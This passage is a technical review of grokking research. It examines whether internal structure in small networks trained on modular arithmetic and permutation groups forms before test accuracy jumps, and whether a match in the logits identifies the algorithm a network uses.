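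## Does a rise before test accuracy show that the mechanism formed first?

Even if a researcher takes all of these precautions and agreement still rises long before test accuracy, whether the mechanism formed first and whether it formed gradually are separate questions. In the main S₅ run of Chughtai and colleagues, the standard representation appeared in the logits about 37,000 epochs before test loss dropped, but it appeared suddenly. In the main modular addition run of Nanda and colleagues, restricted loss fell smoothly and was still falling when test loss dropped, so the mechanism had started to form before the drop but hadn't finished.

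### Memorisation comes first too

A measure can easily rise before test accuracy without showing that the general mechanism has formed. Training accuracy is one example. Sivasankar trained 180 two-layer transformers, 20 on each of nine tasks: combining elements in six different groups, and multiplication modulo 59, 97 and 113. In all 179 runs that grokked, the network fitted its training pairs before it generalised.

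Sivasankar compared this lead with that of a measure of structure in the hidden units of the first block. For each unit, the measure takes the average activation over all input pairs with the same answer, and then the frequency or irreducible representation that is strongest in these averages. Each unit in effect casts one vote. If the most popular of m candidates gets a share v of the votes, the score is

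(v − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

The score is 0 if the votes are spread evenly and 1 if they are unanimous. Multiplication modulo 97 has 48 candidates, so a score of 0.5 means 51% of the units agree. Sivasankar counted a network as synchronised once its score had reached 0.5 and stayed there for 500 steps.

Of the 178 grokked runs that synchronised, 152 did so before they grokked. On every task, however, memorisation came even earlier than synchronisation on average, relative to grokking. Any quantity that changes while the network fits its training pairs will change before grokking.

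Runs that synchronised early were only slightly more likely to grok early, which suggests that the network wasn't mainly waiting for this structure to form. Within tasks, the rank correlation between synchronisation time and grokking time was 0.18, where 1 would mean that the runs always came in the same order and 0 that the orders were unrelated. It was highest on S₅, at 0.53, but one such value among nine tasks could easily be chance. For multiplication modulo 97 it was −0.08. Sivasankar suggests that the remaining delay before grokking depends on how fast weight decay removes the memorised answers, which a measure of agreement between units can't detect.

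The structure can also form before memorisation ends, as the units did in half of the S₅ runs by synchronising before the network had fitted its training pairs. The measure excludes the sign representation on S₅, so this is not the early appearance of the sign representation that Chughtai and colleagues saw in their logits.

### The same activations can give different dates

The point in training at which structure appears also depends on how the researcher looks for it. Modular multiplication is an example, because it becomes addition when numbers are replaced by their exponents. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, starting with the power 0. The numbers 2 and 6 have exponents 2 and 3, which add to 5, and the fifth power of 3 is 5, the same as 2 times 6 modulo 7. When the numbers are listed in order of their exponents, called discrete-logarithm order, the patterns that the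 network needs are regular waves, but they look scrambled in the natural order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6.

Sivasankar computed the score from the same activations with the answers in discrete-logarithm order, in natural order and in 20 random orders. The table shows how many of the 20 networks synchronised before they grokked.

| Modulus | Discrete-logarithm order | Natural order | Random orders |
|---|---|---|---|
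| 59 | 19 | 1 | 2 |
| 97 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| 113 | 13 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who used the natural order would conclude that the structure formed after the jump or not at all. A flat or late curve can therefore mean that the researcher is looking for the wrong pattern. The table also shows that, even with the right order, the structure does not always become visible before the jump. With modulus 113, the networks grokked early, and in seven of the 20 runs the structure became visible only at or after grokking.

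The discrete-logarithm score was the first to synchronise in 59 of the 60 networks, but a fixed threshold favours it because untrained networks already score higher in that order. Modulo 97, 5% of untrained networks score above 0.24 in discrete-logarithm order and above 0.05 in natural order. From those levels, reaching a threshold of 0.5 requires a rise of 0.26 in discrete-logarithm order and 0.45 in natural order. Sivasankar repeated the comparison using an equal rise above each order's untrained level, for rises between 0.10 and 0.35. The discrete-logarithm order still came first in at least 16 of 20 runs for every modulus.

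On one of the six groups, the 32 symmetries of a regular 16-sided polygon, the same check removed the effect. The score based on irreducible representations reached a fixed threshold before the score for random orders in 18 of 19 runs, but there was no significant difference in timing when the two were compared at equal rises. About half of the structure in these networks lay in one-dimensional representations, which the measure leaves out for groups where the order of multiplication matters.

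A small error in the calculation can also hide a lead. Each frequency corresponds to two equally strong complex characters, and in an earlier version of the score, rounding errors determined which of the two a unit counted toward. On one group with 72 elements, a layer in which every unit used the same frequency scored 0.52 instead of 1. Counting the two characters as one raised the number of runs on that group with a lead of any length from 6 to 17 out of 20.

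An earlier version of Sivasankar's paper described synchronisation as a causal precursor of grokking and as the earliest available predictor of when the Fourier circuit forms. Sivasankar withdrew both claims. The experiment behind the causal claim changed weight decay after the units synchronised, but it never changed the synchronisation itself. The significance test was also faulty because its shuffled scores were all practically identical, so almost any difference would have looked significant. In one modular addition run, removing the layer in question lowered accuracy by only 11.9 percentage points, while removing any of the other components lowered it by at least 88, so the structure in that layer may accompany the main computation without performing it.

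### What carries over to logit curves

Memorisation also raises logit agreement, as the scores of lookup tables show, so a rise in agreement before test accuracy isn't enough to show that the mechanism formed first. The comparison between orders suggests a better test. Different readings of the same activations all involve the same memorisation, so memorisation can't explain why one reading rises before another. The equivalent test for logits is to measure how well the predicted logits and scrambled versions of them each agree with the actual logits at every checkpoint, and find when the two curves separate.

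A lookup table for S₅ matches the standard representation four times as well as it matches the sign representation, so using the same threshold for both can date the standard representation too early. It would be fairer to date each component from when it has risen by the same amount above its own baseline.

The choice of basis matters just as much. For multiplication modulo 113, the predicted logits are cos(2πk(log a + log b − log c)/112), where log is the discrete logarithm. If the cosines for addition were used instead, the predicted logits would show almost no agreement with the actual logits of a network that multiplies perfectly.

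The correlation of 0.18 is less likely to carry over to logit agreement. In a vote, a unit with a faint pattern counts as much as one with a strong pattern, so the score can rise before the structure affects the answers. Logit agreement weights each component by its contribution to the output. A rise in logit agreement before test accuracy is therefore stronger evidence that the network is already computing something with the structure, and this lead could be more closely related to grokking time.

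### Putting the early structure to use

A more demanding test is whether the early structure is already enough to get held-out pairs right. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan tested this with the new output layer they fit to the training pairs at each checkpoint. In their 20 networks with modulus 31, the new layer had passed 90% held-out accuracy by update 6,500. The networks themselves reached 90% more than 3,000 updates later, between updates 9,631 and 11,665. At update 6,000, held-out accuracy was over 70% with the new layer and at most 5.7% with the networks' own output layers.

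So the hidden features could already support the right answers before the network's output layer used them. This is better evidence than an early rise in similarity, which doesn't have to be useful for anything. The features may still reflect a shortcut, because the networks trained on 80% of the pairs, so most held-out pairs had their mirror image in the training set.

Another experiment, with modulus 101, rules out this shortcut. Its training set consisted of the pairs whose difference is a non-zero square modulo 101. Since −1 is a square modulo 101, a pair and its mirror image were always either both in the training set or both held out. After 40,000 updates, the new layer classified every held-out pair correctly in ten runs at each of the two smallest main learning rates for the output layer. The networks themselves classified 25% to 47% of the held-out pairs correctly. However, these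 are not typical grokking runs, because the networks still misclassified a few training pairs at that point.

A successful refit shows that a researcher can extract the answers from the features, but not that the network was learning to do so itself. In one network that Kumar and Sankaranarayanan constructed for a proof, the hidden units could express every possible table of answers before training began. A refitted layer became accurate after a single update because small changes in the features led the fit to a better solution.

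On transformers the order was reversed. At modulus 113, the refitted layer reached 50% accuracy after the network did in every run. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan traced this to the fitting method, which weights all 56 frequencies equally. At that time, the transformer's features carried useful signal at only 7 to 13 of them. At the others, the fit picked up memorised answers that were wrong on held-out pairs.

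They then kept only the frequencies that were strongest on the training pairs. The table shows how many updates earlier than the network each alternative reached a given accuracy. Negative numbers mean the alternative reached it later. The figures are medians over ten runs, using only held-out pairs whose mirror images were also held out.

| Alternative output | Modulus 113, 50% | Modulus 113, 90% | Modulus 61, 50% | Modulus 61, 90% |
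|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refitted layer, all frequencies | −1,310 | −2,150 | −680 | −720 |
| Refitted layer, 8 frequencies | 860 | 900 | 800 | −1,160 |
| Refitted layer, 16 frequencies | 500 | 470 | 730 | 610 |
| The network's own logits, 8 frequencies | 810 | 740 | 760 | −1,700 |
| Refitted layer, trained on cross-entropy loss | 30 | 40 | 20 | 80 |

The row for the network's own logits, which involves no refitting or knowledge of the finished network, is the most relevant to agreement curves. At modulus 113, a part of the logits chosen using only training data became accurate about 800 updates before the full logits did. The researchers conclude that this filtering removes memorised terms and doesn't add any signal that the network lacks. In this sense, the mechanism formed before test accuracy rose.

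The lead is nearly the same at 50% and 90% accuracy, so the accuracy of the filtered logits rose about as steeply as that of the network, only earlier. By this measure, the algorithm didn't appear gradually. But accuracy can jump even if the logits change smoothly, so this doesn't show that the algorithm itself formed abruptly.

At modulus 61, logits filtered to eight frequencies reached 90% accuracy 1,700 updates after the network did. Eight were too few, because between 11 and 19 of the 30 frequencies carried useful signal by the time the network reached 90%. With sixteen frequencies, the filtered logits reached 90% before the network, but the researchers chose that number after seeing the results. Whether the mechanism appears to form before test accuracy rises can therefore depend on how many frequencies the test includes.

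Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also used an unusual optimiser. It takes steps of a fixed length, however small the gradient is, for all the weights in the networks with one hidden layer and most of those in the transformers. They tuned the settings on earlier runs, so the lead of 3,000 updates may not hold for networks trained with AdamW.

### Two speeds of learning

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, looked for a similar gap on addition modulo 113, on S₅ and on a parity task with three relevant positions out of 40. They used transformers and plain networks without attention, with three starting points for each. They divided each network into the readout, which is the last layer, and everything before it, which produces the representation.

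To track the representation, they group the input pairs by their correct answer, which gives one cloud of points per answer. They project the clouds onto a few random directions and check whether flat boundaries can still separate them. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of directions for which this works at least half the time. A low value means the answers are robustly separated.

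The critical dimension fell throughout training, whereas it would have stayed level until the jump in test accuracy if the features had formed only then. Depending on the task and the network, about 20% to 80% of the total drop on training pairs came before test accuracy began to rise. On test pairs, the share was about 5% to 50%. Memorisation probably accounts for some of the early drop on training pairs, so the test-pair figures are the better guide. At the low end of their range, nearly all of the drop came during or after the jump.

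The readout behaved differently. Chou and colleagues measured how well the features direct the readout's updates towards the right labels. Before grokking, this alignment was much higher on training pairs than on test pairs. The gap peaked at about the time the network had fitted its training pairs, then shrank towards zero as it generalised. The gap was much smaller in comparison runs without grokking.

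This fits the refit results, in which the output layer also lagged behind the features, but the two studies measure different things. Critical dimension applies to any way of separating the answers. It can fall even if the network doesn't add by rotation, so an early fall is stronger evidence of early progress in general than evidence that a particular algorithm formed early.

Chou and colleagues also describe a delayed jump without such progress. In a known example of grokking on images of handwritten digits, the network starts with weights scaled up more than fourfold and trains on 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. Before test accuracy rose, the critical dimension increased and a newly fitted readout became less accurate, so the representation was getting worse. The delay disappeared with ordinary starting weights and more data. A long plateau followed by a jump is therefore not in itself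 evidence that something useful was forming during the plateau.

### Smooth curves and sharp ones

Chughtai and colleagues write that each representation in their networks' embeddings is "learned suddenly", but also that their findings agree with earlier work in which networks make continuous progress towards a general algorithm. Both can be true on S₅, because several components that appear suddenly at different times can add up to fairly steady progress. This explanation is less likely for modular addition, where the excluded loss for each single frequency was also smooth.

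*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports a sharp change in the same kind of network. Its measure depends on subgroups, which are smaller groups inside the full one. Multiplying every element of a subgroup by the same element of the full group gives a coset, and the cosets divide the group into equal parts. For example, 24 of the 120 reorderings in S₅ leave the fifth object in place. These 24 form a subgroup with five cosets, one for each position where the fifth object can end up.

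Stander and colleagues argue that the networks use such cosets to find the answer, which is a different algorithm from the one Chughtai and colleagues propose. To measure how constant a neuron's input from one of the two reorderings is on each coset, they add up the variances within the cosets and divide by the total variance:

C = Σ Var(within a coset) / Var(total)

A score near zero means that the input hardly changes within any coset. In the run they plotted, the median neuron's score was about 1 for much of training, then fell rapidly to near zero as validation loss became small. They report that other runs look similar, though the change comes at different times.

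Stander and colleagues also followed one neuron closely. It was already half organised by coset at step 100,000, before its score fell sharply from 2.96 to below 0.00001 at step 130,000. The score is the sum of the variances within each coset. The relevant subgroup has 20 elements and therefore six cosets, so a neuron that ignored them would score about 6. A score of 2.96 means that 49% of the variance was within cosets and that differences between cosets explained the other 51%. Stander and colleagues also note that the neuron responded strongly to one of the cosets at step 100,000. The later drop in the score therefore looks more like cleanup than the first appearance of the structure.

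How sudden a change looks depends on the scale, even when two measures contain the same information. Suppose a component's logit similarity rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over 10,000 steps. The fraction of variance it explains is the square of the similarity, so plotting that fraction makes the rise look later and steeper. Halfway through, the similarity is 0.5 but the fraction is only 0.25. The similarity takes 8,000 steps to go from 0.1 to 0.9, and the fraction takes about 6,300.

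A logarithmic vertical axis can have a larger effect. A score that shrinks by the same percentage at every step, from 1 to 0.00001 over 30,000 steps, is a straight line on a logarithmic axis. On a linear axis, 90% of the drop appears in the first 6,000 steps, and the rest is hard to see.

Averaging over runs can make sudden jumps in accuracy look gradual. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) lists five transformers that grokked at steps 9,200, 11,300, 12,000, 12,300 and 26,500. If each had jumped instantly from 0% to 100%, their average accuracy would have climbed to 80% over 3,100 steps, stayed there for 14,200 steps and then risen to 100%.

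Sivasankar reduces this problem by lining up the runs at the step where each one grokked. This keeps the jump in accuracy sharp in the average curve, but averaging can still blur the structural measure. For multiplication modulo 97, the time between synchronisation and grokking had a standard deviation of 1,110 steps, so even if the structure appeared suddenly in every run, its average curve would rise gradually. Plotting individual runs avoids this.

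The spacing of checkpoints limits what even a single run can show. Sivasankar saved the networks every 100 steps, and all the runs on a given task reached the memorisation criterion at the same checkpoint, so it was impossible to test whether runs that memorised earlier also grokked earlier. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan refitted the output layer every 500 updates in their main runs. In all 20, the new layer crossed 90% between updates 6,000 and 6,500, but at this spacing a sudden jump would look the same as a rise that took 400 updates.

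### Can a measure forecast the jump?

A measure that tracked what the network still lacks should let researchers predict when test accuracy will rise. Sivasankar argues that such a measure would have to follow the decay of the memorised answers as well as the growth of the general mechanism, and that researchers should judge it by its errors on runs they did not use to build it. For logits, this means plotting at least two curves on held-out pairs, the size of the fitted part and the size of the residual. These may not be enough, because a residual matters only to the extent that it favours wrong answers.

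The forecast also has to be more accurate than predicting the average grokking time for every run. For multiplication modulo 113, predicting the average would have worked well, because grokking times had a standard deviation of only 289 steps. Adding the average delay between synchronisation and grokking to each run's synchronisation time would have been less accurate, because that delay had a standard deviation of 1,124 steps. Predicting the average would have been the more accurate method in eight of the nine tasks.

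Truong and colleagues make the most ambitious forecasting claim, based on spectral entropy. This measures how evenly the activity in the layer just before the output is spread over its 128 directions. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the variance along the principal directions, the entropy is

H = −Σ p log p / log 128

H is 1 if every direction has an equal share and 0 if one direction has all of it. In ten transformers trained on addition modulo 97, H fell from about 0.78 at the start to an average of 0.609 at the moment of grokking, which is like going from 44 equally strong directions to 19. Under the proposed formula, the time remaining until grokking is proportional to (H − 0.609)^1.65.

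The threshold of 0.609 that Truong and colleagues present is the average entropy at grokking, so crossing it gives no warning in a typical run. Some networks grokked before they reached it, including one at 0.654. In a repeat with five networks, three were still above 0.609 when they grokked. Truong and colleagues say that networks cross the threshold about 1,020 steps before they grok, but that lead comes from another criterion, a fall of more than 0.05 within a short window.

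The reported forecasting error averages 4.1%, or 3.2% for runs left out of the fit. Both figures are for forecasts made "one step" before grokking. The average run grokked at step 14,360, so 4.1% is an error of about 590 steps. A forecast that grokking would happen immediately would have been off by at most 200 steps, even if "one step" means the interval between entropy measurements.

The claimed warning time of 12,370 steps counts from the first forecast within 20% of the actual grokking step, even if later forecasts fall outside that range. A constant forecast of step 14,360 would meet this criterion from the start for any run that groks between about steps 12,000 and 17,900.

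The error over the whole run is a fairer guide. Truong and colleagues give a 95% interval of about ±6,000 steps. The uncertainty they report for the average grokking time suggests that the times of individual runs have a standard deviation of about 4,000 steps. Predicting the average for every run would then give an interval of roughly ±8,000 steps, so the entropy improves the prediction, but not by much.

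Their comparison of seven predictors leaves out the most obvious one, the number of steps so far. The gap between the entropy and its threshold explained 51% of the variance in the remaining time, and the best predictor that didn't use entropy explained 7%. With evenly spaced measurements and the same spread of grokking times, elapsed time alone would explain about 40%. In the five-network repeat, it would explain only about 12%, because one run took 26,500 steps. Runs with very different delays would better test whether entropy adds anything beyond elapsed time.

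The forecast is also less reliable on other tasks and networks. On S₅, the fall in entropy was detectable before grokking in only five of ten runs. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the short training time, which left little room for their detection window. In a network without attention, trained on addition modulo 41, entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the threshold. The formula would have predicted that grokking was imminent, but test accuracy stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps. They attribute this failure to the missing attention layer, but the S₅ networks of Chughtai and colleagues grok without attention.

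Truong and colleagues also tried to show that the fall in entropy drives grokking. During training they mixed 10% of another example's representation into each one. This delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps, and by about 8,300 when they also kept the size of the weights on its usual course. The mixing may have slowed learning in other ways, as they acknowledge, since each representation contained part of another pair's answer. They report that the mixing kept the entropy from falling below the threshold, yet all ten networks in the first experiment still grokked. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a network has to cross the threshold before it groks.

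A measure tied to the task better distinguished the network that never generalised. Truong and colleagues calculated how closely the main directions of the representation follow waves in a + b. In transformers, this alignment rose from about 0.25 after memorisation to about 0.62 at grokking, while a similar measure peaked at 0.05 in the failed network. They used training pairs for the transformers, so memorised answers may account for some of the rise. Repeating the measurement on held-out pairs would show how much of it they explain.

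## Does a match in the logits identify the algorithm inside the network?

Different mechanisms can produce the same logits, so even a perfect match doesn't show which one a network uses. In the best-documented example, two research teams trained the same kind of network on the permutation group S₅. They agreed that the network's logits correlate with the group's characters, but proposed different algorithms to explain why.

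### The case for matrix multiplication

Chughtai and colleagues claim that the network multiplies representation matrices. Part of their evidence is the match between the network's logits and the characters, and the rest comes from inside the network.

The 17 matrix entries of the sign and standard representations explain almost all of the variance in the input weights and 94% of the variance in the output weights. Seven of the 128 neurons handle only the sign representation, 119 handle only the standard one, and two never fire. Chughtai and colleagues recovered the standard matrices ρ(ab) from the neurons' activity with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸. Removing the standard ρ(ab) terms from the neurons raised the loss from 2.4·10⁻⁶ to 7.55, while replacing the neurons' activity with exact matrix entries lowered the original loss by 70%.

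This is strong evidence that the neurons contain ρ(ab), but it doesn't show how they calculate it. The entries of ρ(ab) account for only 11% of the variance of the standard neurons. Another 77% comes from ρ(a) and ρ(b) separately, and 12% remains unexplained. Chughtai and colleagues worked out the multiplication neuron by neuron only for the sign representation, and they expected larger matrices to work similarly.

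### Neurons that track cosets

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks of the same design on S₅ and 100 larger ones on S₆, the group of reorderings of six objects. Apart from the sign representation, they found no evidence that the weights store representation matrices or that the neurons multiply them. A typical neuron's input from a takes only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup, and the same is true of its input from b.

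One of their examples is a neuron that helps to test whether the combined reordering moves the object in place 5 to place 1. Suppose b comes first and a second. Let i be the place to which b moves the object from place 5, and let j be the place from which a moves an object to place 1. The object goes from 5 to 1 exactly when i = j. All the reorderings b with the same i form a coset, and so do all the reorderings a with the same j. The neuron receives these inputs:

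| Place (i or j) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input from b, set by i | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Input from a, set by j | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The two inputs add up to 2(i − j), which is zero only if i = j. But ReLU also turns negative sums into zero, so the neuron outputs zero in 15 of the 25 combinations, and only five of those have i = j. When the neuron fires, the object doesn't end up in place 1, and the output weights can lower the logits of answers that put it there relative to the others. A second neuron with the signs reversed covers the cases where i is smaller than j.

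There are 25 such tests, one for each starting place and end place, and together they identify the reordering. To see why, take an idealised network with one neuron per test, where each neuron lowers the logits of the answers it rules out by the amount it fires. The logit for answer c is then

−2 · Σ ReLU(b(s) − a⁻¹(c(s)))

where the sum runs over the five starting places s. Here b(s) is where the object from place s is after the first reordering, and a⁻¹(c(s)) is where it would have to be for c to be right. For the right answer the two places always agree, so the logit is 0. For a wrong answer the five differences still add up to zero, but they are not all zero. At least one is therefore positive, which makes the logit negative. The network is right on every input pair.

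### How coset tests produce characters

Now suppose that every failed test lowers the logit by the same amount, however far apart the two places are. The logit for c then depends only on how many objects c puts in the right place, which equals the number of objects that abc⁻¹ leaves in place. The standard character is that number minus one, so the centred logits are an exact multiple of the standard character, and the FVE is 100%.

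Stander and colleagues prove more generally that for some subgroups, including those that keep one object in place, the function that counts shared cosets involves only one non-trivial representation. The function is then a combination of that representation's matrix entries. The character is also such a combination, the trace, so the two can correlate. The strength of the correlation depends on how close the function is to the trace.

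With the unequal penalties of the 25-neuron network, the logit similarity with the standard character is 0.73 and the FVE is 53%. So networks that test for cosets can have a perfect fit or a mediocre one, depending on the values they assign to the cosets.

The two accounts are also more similar on S₅ than they first appear. A permutation matrix is a table of zeros and ones that records where each object goes, so each of the 25 tests checks one entry of the permutation matrix of ab. Removing the trivial representation from these 5 × 5 matrices leaves the standard representation. A network that has done all 25 tests therefore has the entries of ρ(ab), which may be why Chughtai and colleagues could recover them so precisely. They even saw clusters in their network's embeddings that matched the cosets of a 12-element subgroup, but weren't sure whether the clusters meant anything.

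The disagreement is about how the neurons compute ρ(ab) from the inputs, and Stander and colleagues found results that the matrix account does not predict. When they removed all neurons whose inputs were not concentrated on cosets, accuracy did not change in 126 of the 128 networks. The output weights of neurons that tracked the same coset had a mean correlation of 0.81. For neurons that tracked cosets of related subgroups, the mean correlation was about zero, even though such neurons often use the same representation.

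### Interventions that fit both accounts

Stander and colleagues then changed their trained S₅ networks in ways that should help or harm a coset algorithm, and the results matched their predictions. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, made the same changes to 128 networks trained on addition modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are the whole group and the identity alone, so these networks can't be using the coset algorithm.

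| Change | S₅: accuracy | S₅: loss | Modulo 53: accuracy | Modulo 53: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 2.0·10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.071 |
| Swap the embeddings of a and b | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs to the neurons | 100% | 2.0·10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.066 |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 22.4 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 3.7·10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
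| Add noise with a mean of 1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.8% | 1.79 |
| Add noise with a mean of −1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.2% | 0.78 |

The effects have the same direction in both groups, so they can't show that the S₅ networks use cosets. Passing these tests is only weak evidence for the coset account, though failing them would have been strong evidence against it. The swap is the least informative test. The order of a and b matters in S₅, so swapping them should make a network fail regardless of its algorithm.

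Replacing ReLU with the absolute value looked like the most distinctive test, because Stander and colleagues saw no reason why this should improve a network that multiplies matrices. Wu and colleagues explain the improvement by writing ReLU(x) as x/2 + |x|/2. In the circuits they found, the x/2 terms cancel when summed over all the neurons, as the five differences do in the 25-neuron network. Only the |x|/2 terms remain, so using |x| instead of ReLU doubles the logits. The losses roughly agree with this explanation. If about ten wrong answers tie for the second-highest logit, doubling the correct answer's lead over them would reduce a loss of 2.0·10⁻⁶ to about 4·10⁻¹³.

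### What both accounts left unexplained

Wu and colleagues conclude that both groups described individual neurons correctly but missed how the neurons work together. The matrix account treats the ReLU step as a black box. The coset account doesn't specify which values the network should assign to the cosets, although a bad choice would make many sums nearly zero and the tests unreliable. Stander and colleagues acknowledge that their account also doesn't explain why each neuron uses a single representation when most subgroups involve several.

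The missing piece is a set of vectors that the representation's matrices only swap among themselves. Wu and colleagues call this a ρ-set. For the standard representation of S₅, it can consist of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each object. In networks trained on S₄, they found a ρ-set whose vectors form the corners of a tetrahedron. If B is a ρ-set, the circuit's logit for answer c is

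−Σ uᵀρ(c)v · ReLU(uᵀρ(a)q − qᵀρ(b)v)

The sum runs over all pairs of vectors u and v in B, with at least one neuron for each pair. The vector q is the same for every pair and only assigns a number to each vector in B. For the standard representation, evenly spaced numbers give the 25-neuron network again, apart from a constant that centring removes.

The formula includes both earlier findings, that each neuron's inputs are combinations of matrix entries from one representation and that these inputs are constant on cosets. The logits depend only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, so the correct answer's logit exceeds the next highest by the same amount for every input pair.

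The size of the ρ-set also helps explain why networks learn the standard representation more often than standard-sign. The smallest useful ρ-set has 5 vectors for standard and 10 for standard-sign, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for standard and 100 for standard-sign. None of the 50 networks of Chughtai and colleagues learned the six-dimensional representation, which would need 400 neurons, and those networks had only 128. But some of them learned one of the five-dimensional representations, which would need 144, so they must have used an incomplete set or another method.

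### Testing an explanation with a proof

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning them into compact proofs of accuracy. A program receives the network's weights and a description of what each neuron supposedly does, and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The guarantee holds even if the description is wrong, but a wrong description usually makes the guaranteed minimum too low to be useful.

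1. The program builds an idealised network that follows the description exactly.
2. It calculates how far the right answer leads in the idealised network. With a ρ-set circuit, one input pair is enough, because the lead is the same for all of them.
3. For each pair, it calculates an upper limit on how much of this lead the real network could lose by differing from the idealised one.
4. It counts the pairs for which the lead is larger than the limit. If the lead is 10 and the real network can lose at most 8 of it, its answer must be right.

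Running the network on all 14,400 pairs of elements of S₅ would give its exact accuracy without any understanding of the mechanism. The proof has to be faster than testing every pair to show that the explanation captures something about the mechanism. For a group of n elements, the work grows as n³ for testing every pair and as n² for the proof. On S₅, the proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for testing every pair.

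Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅, and nearly all were fully accurate. The ρ-set explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them. For most of the others, the guarantee was close to 0%. They inspected the weights and found that 45 of the 100 networks departed from the explanation. In some, q varied between neurons, and others lacked neurons for some pairs of vectors. Among the remaining 55, the average guarantee was 91.7%. The explanation covers fewer networks on other groups, with known departures in 48% of networks on S₄ and 78% on A₅.

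The coset explanation yielded no guarantee for any network. This is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because the explanation doesn't specify many of the weights, and the program had to assume the worst about those. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions may have been too pessimistic. A high guaranteed accuracy is much more informative, because it shows that the explanation describes the weights closely enough to determine the network's answers. Logit agreement can't show this, because it measures only the outputs. Such guarantees have so far worked only for accuracy. When Wu and colleagues tried to guarantee a low loss, they got no meaningful limits.

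### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition has a similar ambiguity. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) describes two ways in which transformers add by angles. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) summarises the difference. Both algorithms place a and b on a circle. The clock then computes the point at the sum of the two angles, as in Fourier multiplication, while the pizza computes the midpoint of the two points, which lies inside the circle. Zhong et al. found that the training settings influence which algorithm a network learns, and that one network can contain both.

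The average of two points on a circle lies at half the sum of their angles, or directly opposite. Its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which is close to zero when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. With modulus 113 and frequency 1, inputs that differ by 56 give a distance of 0.014, so the network gets almost no information about the sum from that frequency. With frequency 2, the same inputs give a distance of 0.9996. Wu and colleagues note that this weakness forces such networks to use several frequencies.

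A sum over ReLU neurons can turn this average into logits. Let A and B be the angles of the two inputs and C the angle of a possible answer, and suppose the neurons have evenly spaced phases φ. Each neuron receives

cos(A+φ) + cos(B+φ) = 2·cos((A−B)/2)·cos((A+B)/2+φ)

and has an output weight of cos(C+2φ). Adding up all the neurons gives logits proportional to

|cos((A−B)/2)| · cos(A+B−C)

The second factor is the clock prediction. The first only makes the logits larger for some input pairs and smaller for others. Its mean over all pairs is 2/π, or 0.64, and its root mean square is √(1/2), or 0.71. The similarity between these logits and the clock prediction is the ratio of the two:

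(2/π) / √(1/2) ≈ 0.90

The FVE is 0.90 squared, or 0.81, and it stays at 0.81 even if the network uses several frequencies, each with its own factor. A network can therefore get a high agreement score without computing the point at a + b that the clock algorithm requires.

If every key frequency carried the full factor, the FVE could not exceed 81%. The main transformer of Nanda and colleagues reached 95%, so not every key frequency in it carries the full factor. Their transformer with an FVE of 64% could be using either method.

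A more specific test is to fit the weight of a frequency in the logits separately for each of the 113 possible gaps between a and b. The weight should be the same at every gap if the network uses the clock algorithm, and should follow |cos(w(a−b)/2)| if it uses the pizza algorithm. A single score over all pairs averages out this difference.

### One algorithm at a higher level

McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The original theorem finds a number from its remainders. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, and the two cosets have only one number in common.

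A prime modulus has no such cosets, but a frequency can produce something similar. With modulus 113, frequency 14 barely separates numbers that are 8 apart, so it narrows the answer down to a set such as c − 16, c − 8, c, c + 8 and c + 16. McCracken and colleagues call this an approximate coset. Other frequencies then rule out the wrong answers in the set.

An explicit bound lies behind their result that few frequencies are enough. Suppose a network uses m frequencies chosen at random, all with a weight of 1. With a probability of at least ρ (here just a number), the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm if

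m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 3.9. Four random frequencies therefore have at least an even chance of giving the right answer a lead of more than 0.4.

McCracken and colleagues tested the idea on transformers and plain networks with one to four layers. In the first layer, they could usually replace each neuron's input with simple waves in a and b without losing accuracy. Later layers of the transformers also needed waves in a + b. With modulus 66, which has exact cosets, the networks tended to use frequencies that match those cosets.

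This supports a shared strategy, but one so abstract that it covers both the clock and the pizza, so it can't show which of them a network uses. The extension to other groups is still a conjecture. For permutations it relies on the coset account of Stander and colleagues, and McCracken and colleagues did not test any groups between the two extremes. For modular addition, a good logit match may identify nothing more specific than the abstract algorithm. It shows that the network combines a few frequencies that all peak at a + b, but not how its neurons do it.

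### Why accurate networks fit so differently

In the one-hidden-layer networks of Chughtai and colleagues, the final FVE ranges from 93% to 98% for addition modulo 113 and from 39% to 85% for S₅. The networks perform about equally well on both tasks, with an average test loss of 1.6·10⁻⁵ for addition and 1.0·10⁻⁵ for S₅. Chughtai and colleagues attribute the low fits to imprecise multiplication in the ReLU layer and don't consider them evidence against their algorithm.

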